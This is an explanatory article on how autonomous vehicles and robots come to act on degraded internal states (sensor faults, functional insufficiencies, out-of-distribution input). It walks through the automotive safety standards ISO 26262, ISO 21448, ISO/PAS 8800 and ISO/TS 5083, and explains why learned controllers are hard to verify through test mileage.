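# Keeping autonomous vehicles and robots from acting on degraded internal states

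## What is a degraded internal state, and why is it dangerous in a moving machine?

An automated vehicle or mobile robot steers and brakes using an estimate of itself and its surroundings that its computers update many times a second. The estimate covers where the machine is, how fast it is moving, what is near it, where those things are heading, and whether its own sensors and brakes work. The machine's internal state consists of this estimate and the stored data and computations behind it. The state is degraded when its sensing, computing, memory or estimates are no longer good enough for the action the machine is about to take. For example, a position error of half a metre may be harmless in an empty yard but may cause the same vehicle to hit a cyclist on a narrow street.

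The controller computes its commands only from its internal state. If that state shows an empty lane when the lane is occupied, the car drives into the obstacle as smoothly as it would drive down a clear road.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A car at dusk is approaching a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. Its cameras record the scene in colour and fine detail. Its lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and its radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Vehicles carry more than one kind of sensor because each kind has different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras as the richest source for identifying objects but sensitive to glare and bad weather, and radar as largely immune to darkness.

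Perception software uses these data to classify a patch of pixels and laser points as a pedestrian and estimate her position and velocity. Tracking links this detection to earlier ones, so the system keeps a single record of her even if a parked van hides her for a second. A prediction module forecasts her path over the next several seconds. The planner computes a trajectory that keeps clear of that path, here by slowing down, and the control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes much the same pipeline as the classical design.

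An early mistake in this chain affects every later step. If perception misses the pedestrian, the later modules have nothing to track or predict and no reason to brake, even though they work correctly. But an engineer can open the log afterwards and see that the pedestrian was missing from the list of detected objects. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint the malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular approach.

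End-to-end driving gives up some of that. It relies on a learned controller, a function whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) sketches a plain version in which a single learned module replaces the whole chain. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites one such method, which maps a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command directly to a driving action. Between input and output are large arrays of numbers with no agreed meaning, so there is no list of objects that could be checked for a missing pedestrian.

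How opaque such a network is depends on its design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that many influential systems keep structured intermediate representations, such as maps of which space is occupied. Other networks learn object detection as a side task. These outputs help, but a side output that shows a pedestrian does not prove that the pedestrian influenced the braking command.

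### Fault, error, failure, and the case where nothing is broken

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the exact meanings of "error", "fault" and "failure" in this field. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error. A failure occurs when the system's externally visible behaviour departs from correct behaviour. For example, a charged particle might strike a memory chip (the fault) and flip one bit, so that the stored distance to a lorry changes from 40 m to 104 m (the error) and the car brakes too late (the failure).

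Many errors never cause a failure. The next cycle may overwrite the wrong distance before anything uses it. Faults can also lie dormant, as a bug in the code for tunnels does until the car enters one. The terms fault, error and failure apply at every level of a machine. The guidelines to ISO's car industry standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), describe a component's failure as a fault in the larger item that contains it. For example, a camera's maker would call a dead camera a failure, while the designer of the perception system would call it a fault.

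(The vocabulary is not universal. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software engineering standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which is nearly the reverse order.)

Often the internal state is wrong even though nothing in the machine has broken. A camera with low sun in its lens is working as built, and so is a detector that misses a pedestrian against the glare. ISO 21448, the companion standard for such cases, calls this a functional insufficiency. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that either the specification left something out or the technology has reached its limits, and a particular circumstance, the triggering condition, turns that shortfall into hazardous behaviour. The machine may miss an object, predict a path wrongly or, as *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies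 in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also lists, detect a ghost object that is not there. The resulting state is as wrong as one that a broken part produces, but a diagnostic check that looks only for broken parts will miss it.

Functional insufficiencies may well be more common than faults. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of disengagements, which occur when the automation stops driving or a test driver takes over. The analysis attributed 14% of these to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. The figures are old and second-hand, and they count disengagements rather than crashes, so they indicate only roughly which problem is more common.

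### Who takes over

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The levels matter here mainly because they determine the fallback, meaning who or what deals with the situation when normal driving cannot continue. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a human driver, who supervises it and must be ready to take over at any instant. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task without a supervisor, at least under stated conditions. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 ADS must provide its own fallback within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. A Level 5 ADS must do so everywhere.

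Drivers are a less reliable fallback than the scale of automation levels suggests. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concluded that a driver at Level 2 can't always be assumed to take over immediately, and analysed an inattentive driver as a separate case. They cite simulator studies in which less than an hour of automated driving lengthened drivers' braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels an extra 24 to 45 m in that time. Other studies they cite suggest that drivers take about ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

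### Six kinds of degraded state

A machine's state can go bad in at least six ways. The example for each is invented, and real events tend to mix them.

A sensor can stop detecting its surroundings or lose its calibration. If a car-wash brush knocks a van's front camera two degrees to one side, the images stay sharp, but every object 50 m ahead appears about 1.7 m from its true position. Possenti and colleagues list many less obvious causes, including dead pixels, fading lidar lasers, water on a radar cover and sensors whose clocks have drifted apart. They also note that public datasets of adverse driving conditions mostly cover weather, with little on internal hardware and calibration faults.

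Hardware faults can corrupt a vehicle's computation. For example, a failing memory cell in a shuttle bus could reverse the sign of a steering correction, making the shuttle steer away from the lane centre instead of towards it. A second computer can guard against this, but Avižienis and colleagues observe that some faults, such as a burst of electromagnetic radiation, cause errors in several components at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

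A computation can also be correct but late. For example, a robotaxi in a crowded square has to process 300 people instead of 30, and each cycle takes 400 milliseconds instead of 100. The planner then receives positions that were accurate when measured but are now out of date. Faults that appear only above a certain load are also hard to reproduce in a workshop.

A machine's memory of the last few seconds can be lost or wrong even when its sensors work and it reads every camera frame correctly. For example, a cyclist rides behind a parked lorry, the tracker deletes her after one second out of sight, and the planner treats the gap beyond the lorry as free.

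Another kind of degraded state comes from input unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution input. For example, a swan-shaped carnival float might block half a street. The network has never processed anything like it and labels it "vegetation" with high confidence, so the planner allows the car to brush past. Such inputs are difficult to design for because they are hard to list in advance. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, found that designers typically back their handling of physical hazards with formal guarantees but still rely heavily on testing for out-of-distribution anomalies.

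The last kind arises only when a vehicle depends on a person somewhere else. For example, a driverless shuttle stops at roadworks, and a remote operator approves a path past a digger. Then the connection drops and the digger swings round. The approval is still in the shuttle's memory, and the operator cannot withdraw it.

### Detected and undetected

Whether the machine has detected the problem probably matters more for safety than which of the six it is. If the van's camera stops sending images, software can detect the loss, slow the van and rely on radar. The camera that the brush knocked askew produces no such signal. Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if a message or signal indicates it, and latent if it is present without one. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) lists the possible outcomes for a vehicle in an undetected hazardous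 state as a crash, later detection, or a return to normal by itself. In the last case, the trip record may show no sign of the problem.

Redundancy can make this worse. Systems that fuse several sensors give less weight to the poor data and keep operating, but Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion alone does not identify the faulty sensor. A car could therefore have only one good sensor left without having recorded a warning.

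A vehicle also can't observe some quantities on the road, such as how many pedestrians its detector is missing. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and suggests substitutes, including the perception model's own uncertainty estimates, or the weather, time of day and vehicle speed.

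*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) injected faults into openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program, and found that roughly 30% of the hazardous scenarios produced no alert. When alerts did come, they came on average 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the scenario, which is more than the roughly 1.8 seconds drivers need to react to a visual warning. The software has changed a great deal since, so the 30% figure is out of date, but a supervising driver can still do little about an error that triggers no alert and that she cannot see for herself.

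### How long there is, and why switching off may not help

Designers describe what a system does after a fault with two main terms. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps working, at least long enough to reach one. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found both in wide use without definitions and proposed a stricter scheme. For a combination of faults *f*, they set *o(f)* = 1 if the system is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A value of 0 means fail-safe and −1 means fail-unsafe. At 1, the system is fail-operational if it retains at least its normal performance, and "fail-degraded" if it retains less. (The looser usage of fail-operational covers both.)

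Their example is a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. A fault makes motor A go limp, which is fail-safe behaviour for the motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full range of steering torque, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply only part of that range but still enough to steer safely. These labels hold only for the faults someone has considered, and a single combination of faults outside that set is enough to invalidate the label for the whole system.

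The time available for any of this is the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the hazard it would cause if nothing intervened. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which borrows the idea for networked devices, divides the response into the time to detect the fault and the time to react to it. The sum has to be shorter than the interval:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

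A car moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m, about three car lengths, during half a second of undetected error. Whether that matters depends on how much stopping distance the car has to spare. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop, so it would stop 5 m short of a stationary lorry 80 m ahead. But if the lorry is missing from the car's internal state for the first half second, the car starts braking 15 m later and hits the lorry at about 11 m/s, or nearly 40 km/h.

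The traditional response to a fault is to cut the power. This works for a machine that is no longer hazardous once its motor stops, such as a pump. It also works tolerably well for lane centring with an attentive driver, since switching the function off leaves the driver to steer. Brewer and colleagues include a switched-off mode among the possible safe states.

If a driverless car's driving system switches off at 30 m/s, the car keeps moving with no steering. If its wheels straighten on a bend of 500 m radius, it is 0.9 m off its line after one second and 3.6 m off after two, which is about the width of a lane. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires fail-operational behaviour when deactivation does not immediately lead to a safe state, which means that a redundant part of the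 system has to keep driving. Even a controlled stop may leave some danger because, as Stolte and colleagues note, the condition in which a vehicle comes to rest can itself pose an unacceptable risk. For example, the car may have stopped in a live lane just beyond a bend.

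## What do vehicle safety standards require when the decision system fails?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published four documents that bear on this question for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where every part works as built and the vehicle still does something dangerous. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to vehicle systems that use AI, and ISO/TS 5083 applies to a complete ADS. (Whether a manufacturer has to follow any of them is a matter for regulators.)

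The standards differ in which causes of a hazard they cover. For example, a car is standing at a pedestrian crossing while a woman walks across, 5 m in front of the bumper. The car accelerates at 4 m/s² and hits her 1.6 seconds later at about 23 km/h. Which standard applies depends on why the car accelerated, even though her injuries are the same in each case.

### ISO 26262: when something has malfunctioned

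Suppose first that the car has a human driver and accelerates because of a fault in the electronics between the accelerator pedal and the motor. Under ISO 26262, engineers analyse this hazard before they design anything. They combine the hazard (uncontrolled acceleration) with an operational situation (standing at an occupied crossing) to get a hazardous event, which they rate on three scales.

Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill. Exposure runs from E1, for situations that hardly ever occur, to E4, for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where almost anyone could prevent the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers could. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Events below level A need only ordinary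 quality management, abbreviated QM. For events of severity S3, the levels are:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very rare) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (under 1% of driving time) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (1% to 10%) | A | B | C |
| E4 (over 10%) | B | C | D |

Adding the three numbers reproduces the whole scheme: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

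The event at the crossing could kill, so it is S3. Cars in towns spend much of their time near pedestrians, so E4 is defensible. The driver is probably resting a foot on the brake, which suggests C2. The sum is 9, which gives level C. But an assessor who thinks 1.6 seconds is too short for a startled driver will choose C3 and get level D. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) lists such variations in assessing integrity levels among its observations on the standard.

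Becker and colleagues, in a study for the US regulator NHTSA, applied the opening phase of ISO 26262 to errant throttle signals in electric cars. They used a hazard and operability study to examine what would happen if each function delivered too much, too little or the wrong thing. They used failure mode and effects analysis to work upwards from the ways individual parts can fail, and systems theoretic process analysis to find commands that would be unsafe in a particular context even if no part had failed. From these analyses they derived 7 safety goals for the vehicle and 202 safety requirements for the accelerator system. Some of the requirements lay outside what ISO 26262 calls for at this stage.

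A safety goal states what must not happen and has the integrity level of the hazard it addresses. Here the goal might be "The car must not accelerate without a valid request." Engineers then define a safe state and the time allowed for reaching it. At the crossing, the safe state could be zero motor torque. If a monitor detects unrequested motor torque and cuts it within 200 milliseconds, the car has moved 8 cm and is rolling at 3 km/h, which the driver can handle.

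### Diagnostic coverage and the hardware target

The standards set numerical requirements for random hardware failures. Diagnostic coverage is the share of an element's dangerous failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Suppose the chip controlling the torque has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Coverage of 90% leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour undetected and uncontrolled, and coverage of 99% leaves 5 × 10⁻⁹.

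Engineers usually quote the level D target as fewer than 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour that would violate a given safety goal. That is one failure per 100 million hours of operation. The chip therefore meets the target with the better diagnostics and misses it by a factor of five with the worse ones. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would total 300 million hours, so even a fleet that just met the target could have about three such failures a year.

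The 10⁻⁸ target covers only part of what ISO 26262 counts as a malfunction. Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, divides the root causes of malfunctions into random hardware faults and systematic defects, such as programming mistakes. A programming mistake has no natural failure rate, because it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. For systematic defects, the standard relies on more rigorous development at higher integrity levels, with more review, stricter testing and closer tracing of each requirement to the code that implements it. The 10⁻⁸ figure does not measure how often a perception network misses a pedestrian.

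### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Building a complicated component to level D is expensive. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between elements that can each fulfil it, and develop each element to a lower level. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or one at C and one at A. At the crossing, the motor controller could limit torque to the requested value while a separate monitor, on its own processor, cuts power if the limit fails. The split reduces the development effort for each element, but the hardware target for the whole function stays at level D.

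All this depends on the two elements failing independently. If each fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one trip in 100 million. But if they share a power supply that disables both on one trip in a million, that common-cause failure accounts for about 99% of double failures and makes them roughly a hundred times as common as they would be if the elements were independent.

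Ward, who heads functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, treats independence and "freedom from interference" as central to ISO 26262 and explains why they are getting harder to show. The committee designed the standard for cars with separate brake and steering systems. Manufacturers now put many functions on a few central computers, so the boundaries between systems are no longer obvious. Learned controllers probably add another difficulty, because two networks on separate chips with separate power supplies can still miss the same pedestrian if both were trained on the same photographs.

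### What changes when nobody is driving

If the car at the crossing has no driver, no one on board can brake, so the controllability rating rises from C2 to C3, the sum from 9 to 10, and the event from level C to level D. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. If no one on board can ever intervene, almost every hazard is rated C3, and the scale no longer distinguishes between them.

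The car's automatic emergency braking is part of the design under assessment. If a manufacturer relies on it to regain a better rating, it needs an integrity level of its own. Controllability takes account of other people at the scene as well as the driver, so in principle the woman's chance of jumping clear counts. But it counts for little here, because she has only 1.6 seconds and is looking at the far kerb.

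The safe state also changes without a driver. Zero torque was enough when a driver could brake afterwards, but on a slope, a driverless car with zero torque keeps rolling towards anyone in its path. The safety goal therefore has to include braking, along with the power supply, wiring and computing the brakes need. At higher speeds, it also has to include steering.

The driver also did much that the analysis left out. Koopman and Widen say engineers used to rely on the driver to cope with unforeseen objects, stay within the vehicle's operating limits, fit in with other road users and obey the law. A C2 rating for one hazard covers only a small part of this work.

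The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. A third edition has reached the working-draft stage, and comments on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, which defines the terms, closed on 3 March 2026. The expected publication date has slipped. In slides from January 2024, Ward gave the last quarter of 2027 as likely. In July 2026, the training and consulting company Omnex (2026) expected the second draft in late 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The draft's scope is still hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

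### ISO 21448: when everything works as built

Now suppose that every chip in the driverless car is working properly. Low sun beyond the crossing makes the woman's pale coat blend into the glare on the wet road, and the detector misses her. The planner therefore treats the crossing as empty and requests an acceleration of 4 m/s², which the motor delivers exactly. The monitor compares requested torque with delivered torque and, because they match, does not intervene.

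ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), often called SOTIF, applies when the decision system fails without a malfunction under ISO 26262. It covers functions that depend on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms, at automation levels 1 to 5. It also covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators whose input can affect the vehicle's decisions. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers and is not meant for established functions such as airbags.

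The glare together with the pale coat is the triggering condition. It exposes a shortfall in performance, because the detector can't pick out a pale figure against a bright background. The shortfall could instead have been in the specification. For example, the designers might have let the car move off once a pedestrian has left its lane, without considering that she might turn back. The car would then follow its rule and move off even though the detector saw her clearly.

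ISO 21448 sorts the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a pedestrian in flat daylight, tested many times | Area 4: a pedestrian on stilts, never tested, whom the car would detect anyway |
| Hazardous | Area 2: the pale coat in low sun, once the engineers have found it | Area 3: a man carrying a mirror, never tested, whom the car would miss |

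The aim is to make the two hazardous areas small enough. Engineers reduce area 2 by changing the car's design or restricting its use. They might add a radar check before the car pulls away from a crossing, or bar the car from certain streets when the sun is low. Then they test the known scenarios again to see whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Area 3 is harder because engineers can't test a scenario they haven't thought of. They first have to find these scenarios, which moves them into area 2. They can reason from the physics of each sensor to the conditions that would defeat it, vary the weather, lighting and traffic at random in simulation, drive long distances on real roads, and study what happens to vehicles already in service. These methods support an estimate of the remaining risk, but they don't show that area 3 is empty. The manufacturer compares the estimate with an acceptance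 criterion that it set beforehand. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to set and justify this criterion, but it specifies no number comparable to the 10⁻⁸ target.

How well test driving works depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. If a vehicle has ten undiscovered triggering conditions, and each turns up once in 100,000 hours of driving, together they cause a hazardous event about every 10,000 hours. After 100,000 hours of test driving, the engineers will probably have found and fixed about six of the ten, which cuts the rate by more than half.

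If there are instead a thousand conditions, each occurring once in 10 million hours, the combined rate is still one event in 10,000 hours. The same 100,000 hours of testing again produce about ten events, but almost certainly from ten different conditions. Fixing all ten leaves 990, and the rate falls by 1%.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* makes this objection to ISO 21448, though without these numbers. If hazards are "heavy-tailed", meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many rare causes, a manufacturer may not be able to find enough of them before release. Koopman and Widen grant that the standard provides for iterative improvement as new hazards emerge, but they criticize it for still presuming that risk is already acceptable at release.

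The 2022 edition is the first and is still in force. ISO has marked it for revision and opened a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's listed scope is identical to that of the 2022 edition, including the exclusions.

### ISO/PAS 8800: when the part in question learned its job

ISO 21448 applies whether engineers programmed a pedestrian detector by hand or trained it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers issues specific to AI, mainly machine learning. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and with less consensus.

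The AI document covers three ways in which an AI element can contribute to unsafe behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Any of them could lead to the same collision at the crossing. In an output insufficiency, the trained network could run exactly as its developers left it and still give the woman in the glare a confidence score just under the threshold for a pedestrian. A systematic error could arise if a programmer swapped the red and blue channels in the software that feeds images to the network, so that every picture in the production car differed slightly from those in training. In a random hardware error, a memory cell could flip a bit in one of the network's stored weights. The last two would be malfunctions under ISO 26262, and the first would be an insufficiency under ISO 21448. The AI document therefore covers both categories, which the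 two older standards treat separately.

A detector learns what a pedestrian looks like from its training data rather than from a written rule, so ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety requirements to the data. For the crossing, a requirement might set a minimum share of images with the sun less than ten degrees above the horizon, a range of clothing colours within those images, and a maximum rate of wrong labels. Another might require the test images to come from towns that don't appear in the training set. Reviewers can then check the data for gaps that would otherwise show up only when the detector missed a pedestrian.

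*Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from the British standards body BSI, described a framework for every phase of development and deployment, beginning with deriving safety requirements. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a white paper from eleven companies including BMW, Baidu and Intel, had already outlined a similar cycle for deep neural networks in an appendix: define the task, specify the data and the network's architecture, develop and evaluate, then deploy and monitor.

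In a fleet of these cars, monitoring software might flag each time the radar detected something on a crossing and the camera network did not. Engineers would review the recordings, find the pale coats, and add those examples to the data for the next version. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such monitoring even when it runs outside the vehicle, because it can indirectly affect the vehicle's safety.

However, the document does not set a pass mark. According to its scope, it provides "safety-related properties" that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not go into the details of particular methods, and ISO gives deep neural networks, which most pedestrian detectors use, as an example. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

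ISO/PAS 8800 will probably be replaced soon. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publication, and has abandoned two preliminary projects for a new specification in several parts. By early October 2026 it had registered projects for a full international standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is meant to set the definitions. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is meant to set general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, leaving specific methods such as machine learning to later parts. The scopes of both parts refer only to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 text lists three kinds. The German standards body, DIN, also lists a report with worked cases, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, as a project that began in June 2026.

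### ISO/TS 5083: putting the pieces together

Three teams could each meet one of the three documents above without anyone having to show that the whole car is safe to deploy. One team could report that the torque electronics meet level D, another that the known glare scenarios pass, and a third that the training data meet their requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) starts from the complete vehicle with a Level 3 or Level 4 ADS. It sets out safety principles and top-level objectives, and covers design, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.

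For the crossing, the top-level objective might be that the ADS does not drive into people crossing lawfully. Engineers work down from that objective to specific causes of failure. ISO 26262 covers a wrong torque command, and ISO 21448 covers a failure to detect a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to the neural network that missed the pedestrian. ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, covers an attacker forging the "crossing clear" message. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient by themselves for Levels 3 to 5. They say ISO/TS 5083 adds system-level principles, risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after deployment, and fits with UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous-vehicle safety cases.

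Much of the approach comes from a white paper by Wood and colleagues, which fed into a 2020 ISO technical report that ISO/TS 5083 has replaced. The paper divides automated driving into thirteen capabilities. Seven are for normal operation, including locating the vehicle, perceiving nearby objects and predicting their movements. The other six are for degraded operation, and include reacting to insufficient performance as well as to failures. This covers cases like the car in the glare, where the system can perform poorly even though no part has broken.

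ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification that gives guidance, and it is also described that way in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* by HORIBA MIRA, the firm that led the British delegation to the working group. The specification exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when it appeared in April 2025, including every robotaxi on the road at the time. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 and now has a second edition at the working-draft stage. All four documents are therefore current but under revision.

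### A healthy network with a false belief

The case of the woman in the glare, like almost any similar case, falls within the scope of at least one standard, but whether that protects her is disputed. The network has not malfunctioned, and the car is within its operational design domain (ODD), on a permitted street in permitted weather. Its internal state wrongly represents the crossing as empty, with high confidence.

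Koopman and Widen argue that the way standards define safety is an obstacle to achieving it. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and the risk it considers comes from malfunctioning behaviour, which means a departure from the design intent. The standard therefore assumes that a vehicle that carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. Industry practice assesses hazards one at a time. A vehicle passes if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and the standard does not explicitly require anyone to add the risks up.

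They are less critical of ISO 21448, which drops malfunction from its definition of a hazard, but they doubt that developers can draw the boundaries it relies on. If too few people in the training images wore yellow, a network may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person. An ODD would not normally list the clothing colours on which the network is reliable, because nobody knows that the limit exists. The car can therefore meet every written condition of its ODD in a situation it can't handle, and checking those conditions will not reveal the problem. In one of their cases from the road, a robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, disregarded the back half although it had detected it, and hit the bus.

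They propose redefining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which acceptable risk is only one, and removing the words that limit a safety case to a given environment. They rejected the alternative of having engineers read the current definitions more broadly, because companies that want cheap compliance have a strong incentive to read them narrowly. Ward, who works on standards, similarly reports "tick box" attitudes among users of ISO 26262, although the standard specifies what they have to achieve and mostly leaves the method to them.

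He answers the wider criticism by arguing that ISO 26262 is only one part of the scheme. Product safety has to consider causes beyond malfunction, and separate standards cover intended behaviour and malicious action. He concedes that nobody has settled how to manage the dependencies and conflicts between them. The committees evidently still accept this division, since the drafts of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both leave the boundary in their scopes unchanged. There is a case for keeping it, because hardware engineers have nearly twenty years' experience with ISO 26262 and its methods work well for components that break. If "malfunction" included every missed pedestrian, they would have to work with failure rates that no one could calculate from a parts list.

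The criticism that safety standards cover only broken components is fair to ISO 26262 but mostly unfair to the other standards. The criticism is more justified when applied to rigour, because the requirements are stricter for hardware faults. If a flipped bit keeps the network from detecting a person, the manufacturer has to meet a target for hardware failures and show what share of them its diagnostics catch. When glare is the cause, the manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criterion and supports it with tests of the conditions its engineers thought of or happened to encounter.

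A torque error is also easier to detect than a perception error. The torque monitor compares the torque the planner requested with the torque the motor delivered. One of the capabilities that Wood and colleagues list is determining whether the system is falling short of its specified performance. The car in the glare needs this capability, but to find the error in its picture of the crossing, it would have to compare that picture with the crossing itself, and it has only sensor data, some of which produced the error.

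## Why is a learned controller hard to verify before it is deployed?

Verifying a controller means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it will behave correctly in the situations it will meet. This is manageable for the torque monitor in the car at the pedestrian crossing, because its job can be described in one sentence and engineers can work through the whole range of its two numerical inputs. The job of a network that drives, or that finds pedestrians for the planner, can't be described so briefly, and the network has too many possible inputs for engineers to work through them all.

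Nobody has a complete written definition of correct driving. "Stop for pedestrians at a crossing" leaves open whether a child sitting on a scooter counts, and what to do when a police officer stands on the crossing and waves the car through. A rule against crossing a solid line conflicts with the need to get past a broken-down lorry. Developers avoid the problem by collecting examples of good driving and training a network on them. They can then compare the network's driving with more examples, but they have no specification to check it against.

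There are also far too many possible inputs to test. One frame from a two-megapixel colour camera consists of about 6.2 million numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. Nearly all of those frames are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody knows how to specify the rest. Engineers can infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but they can't safely infer how a network will behave on untested inputs from its results on similar ones. For example, a network that recognises a woman in a grey coat and in a white coat may still miss her in a cream one.

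The failures that matter most are rare. In 2013, US roads had about one death per 92 million miles driven, a distance that would take one person about 7,600 years to drive at 12,000 miles a year. A small test fleet could therefore run for years without a fatal crash even if its controller were several times as deadly as the average human driver.

### Counting miles

The most direct test is to let the cars drive and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

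Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, and every mile carries the same small, independent risk. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very nearly e^(−*rn*). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the car is better than *r* needs a distance that a car as bad as *r* would survive by luck only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

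n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

With *r* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the required distance is about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would reduce the distance to between 214 and 272 million miles.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Even then, the tester has shown only that the car beats the human average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the car's death rate to within 20%, if that rate is close to the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, during which the fleet would be involved in about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive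 that far.

Injuries are much easier. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives less than 4 million miles.

### What the largest fleet has shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, now runs driverless robotaxis in more than ten US cities. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its robotaxis had driven over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million and says it grows by about 50 million each quarter, so the fleet has presumably passed 275 million by now.

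However, the formula for zero deaths no longer applies. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car, apparently none of them Waymo's fault. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates two of them to 2025: a pile-up in San Francisco that a human driver started, and a motorcyclist's death in Arizona. The third happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cut-off.

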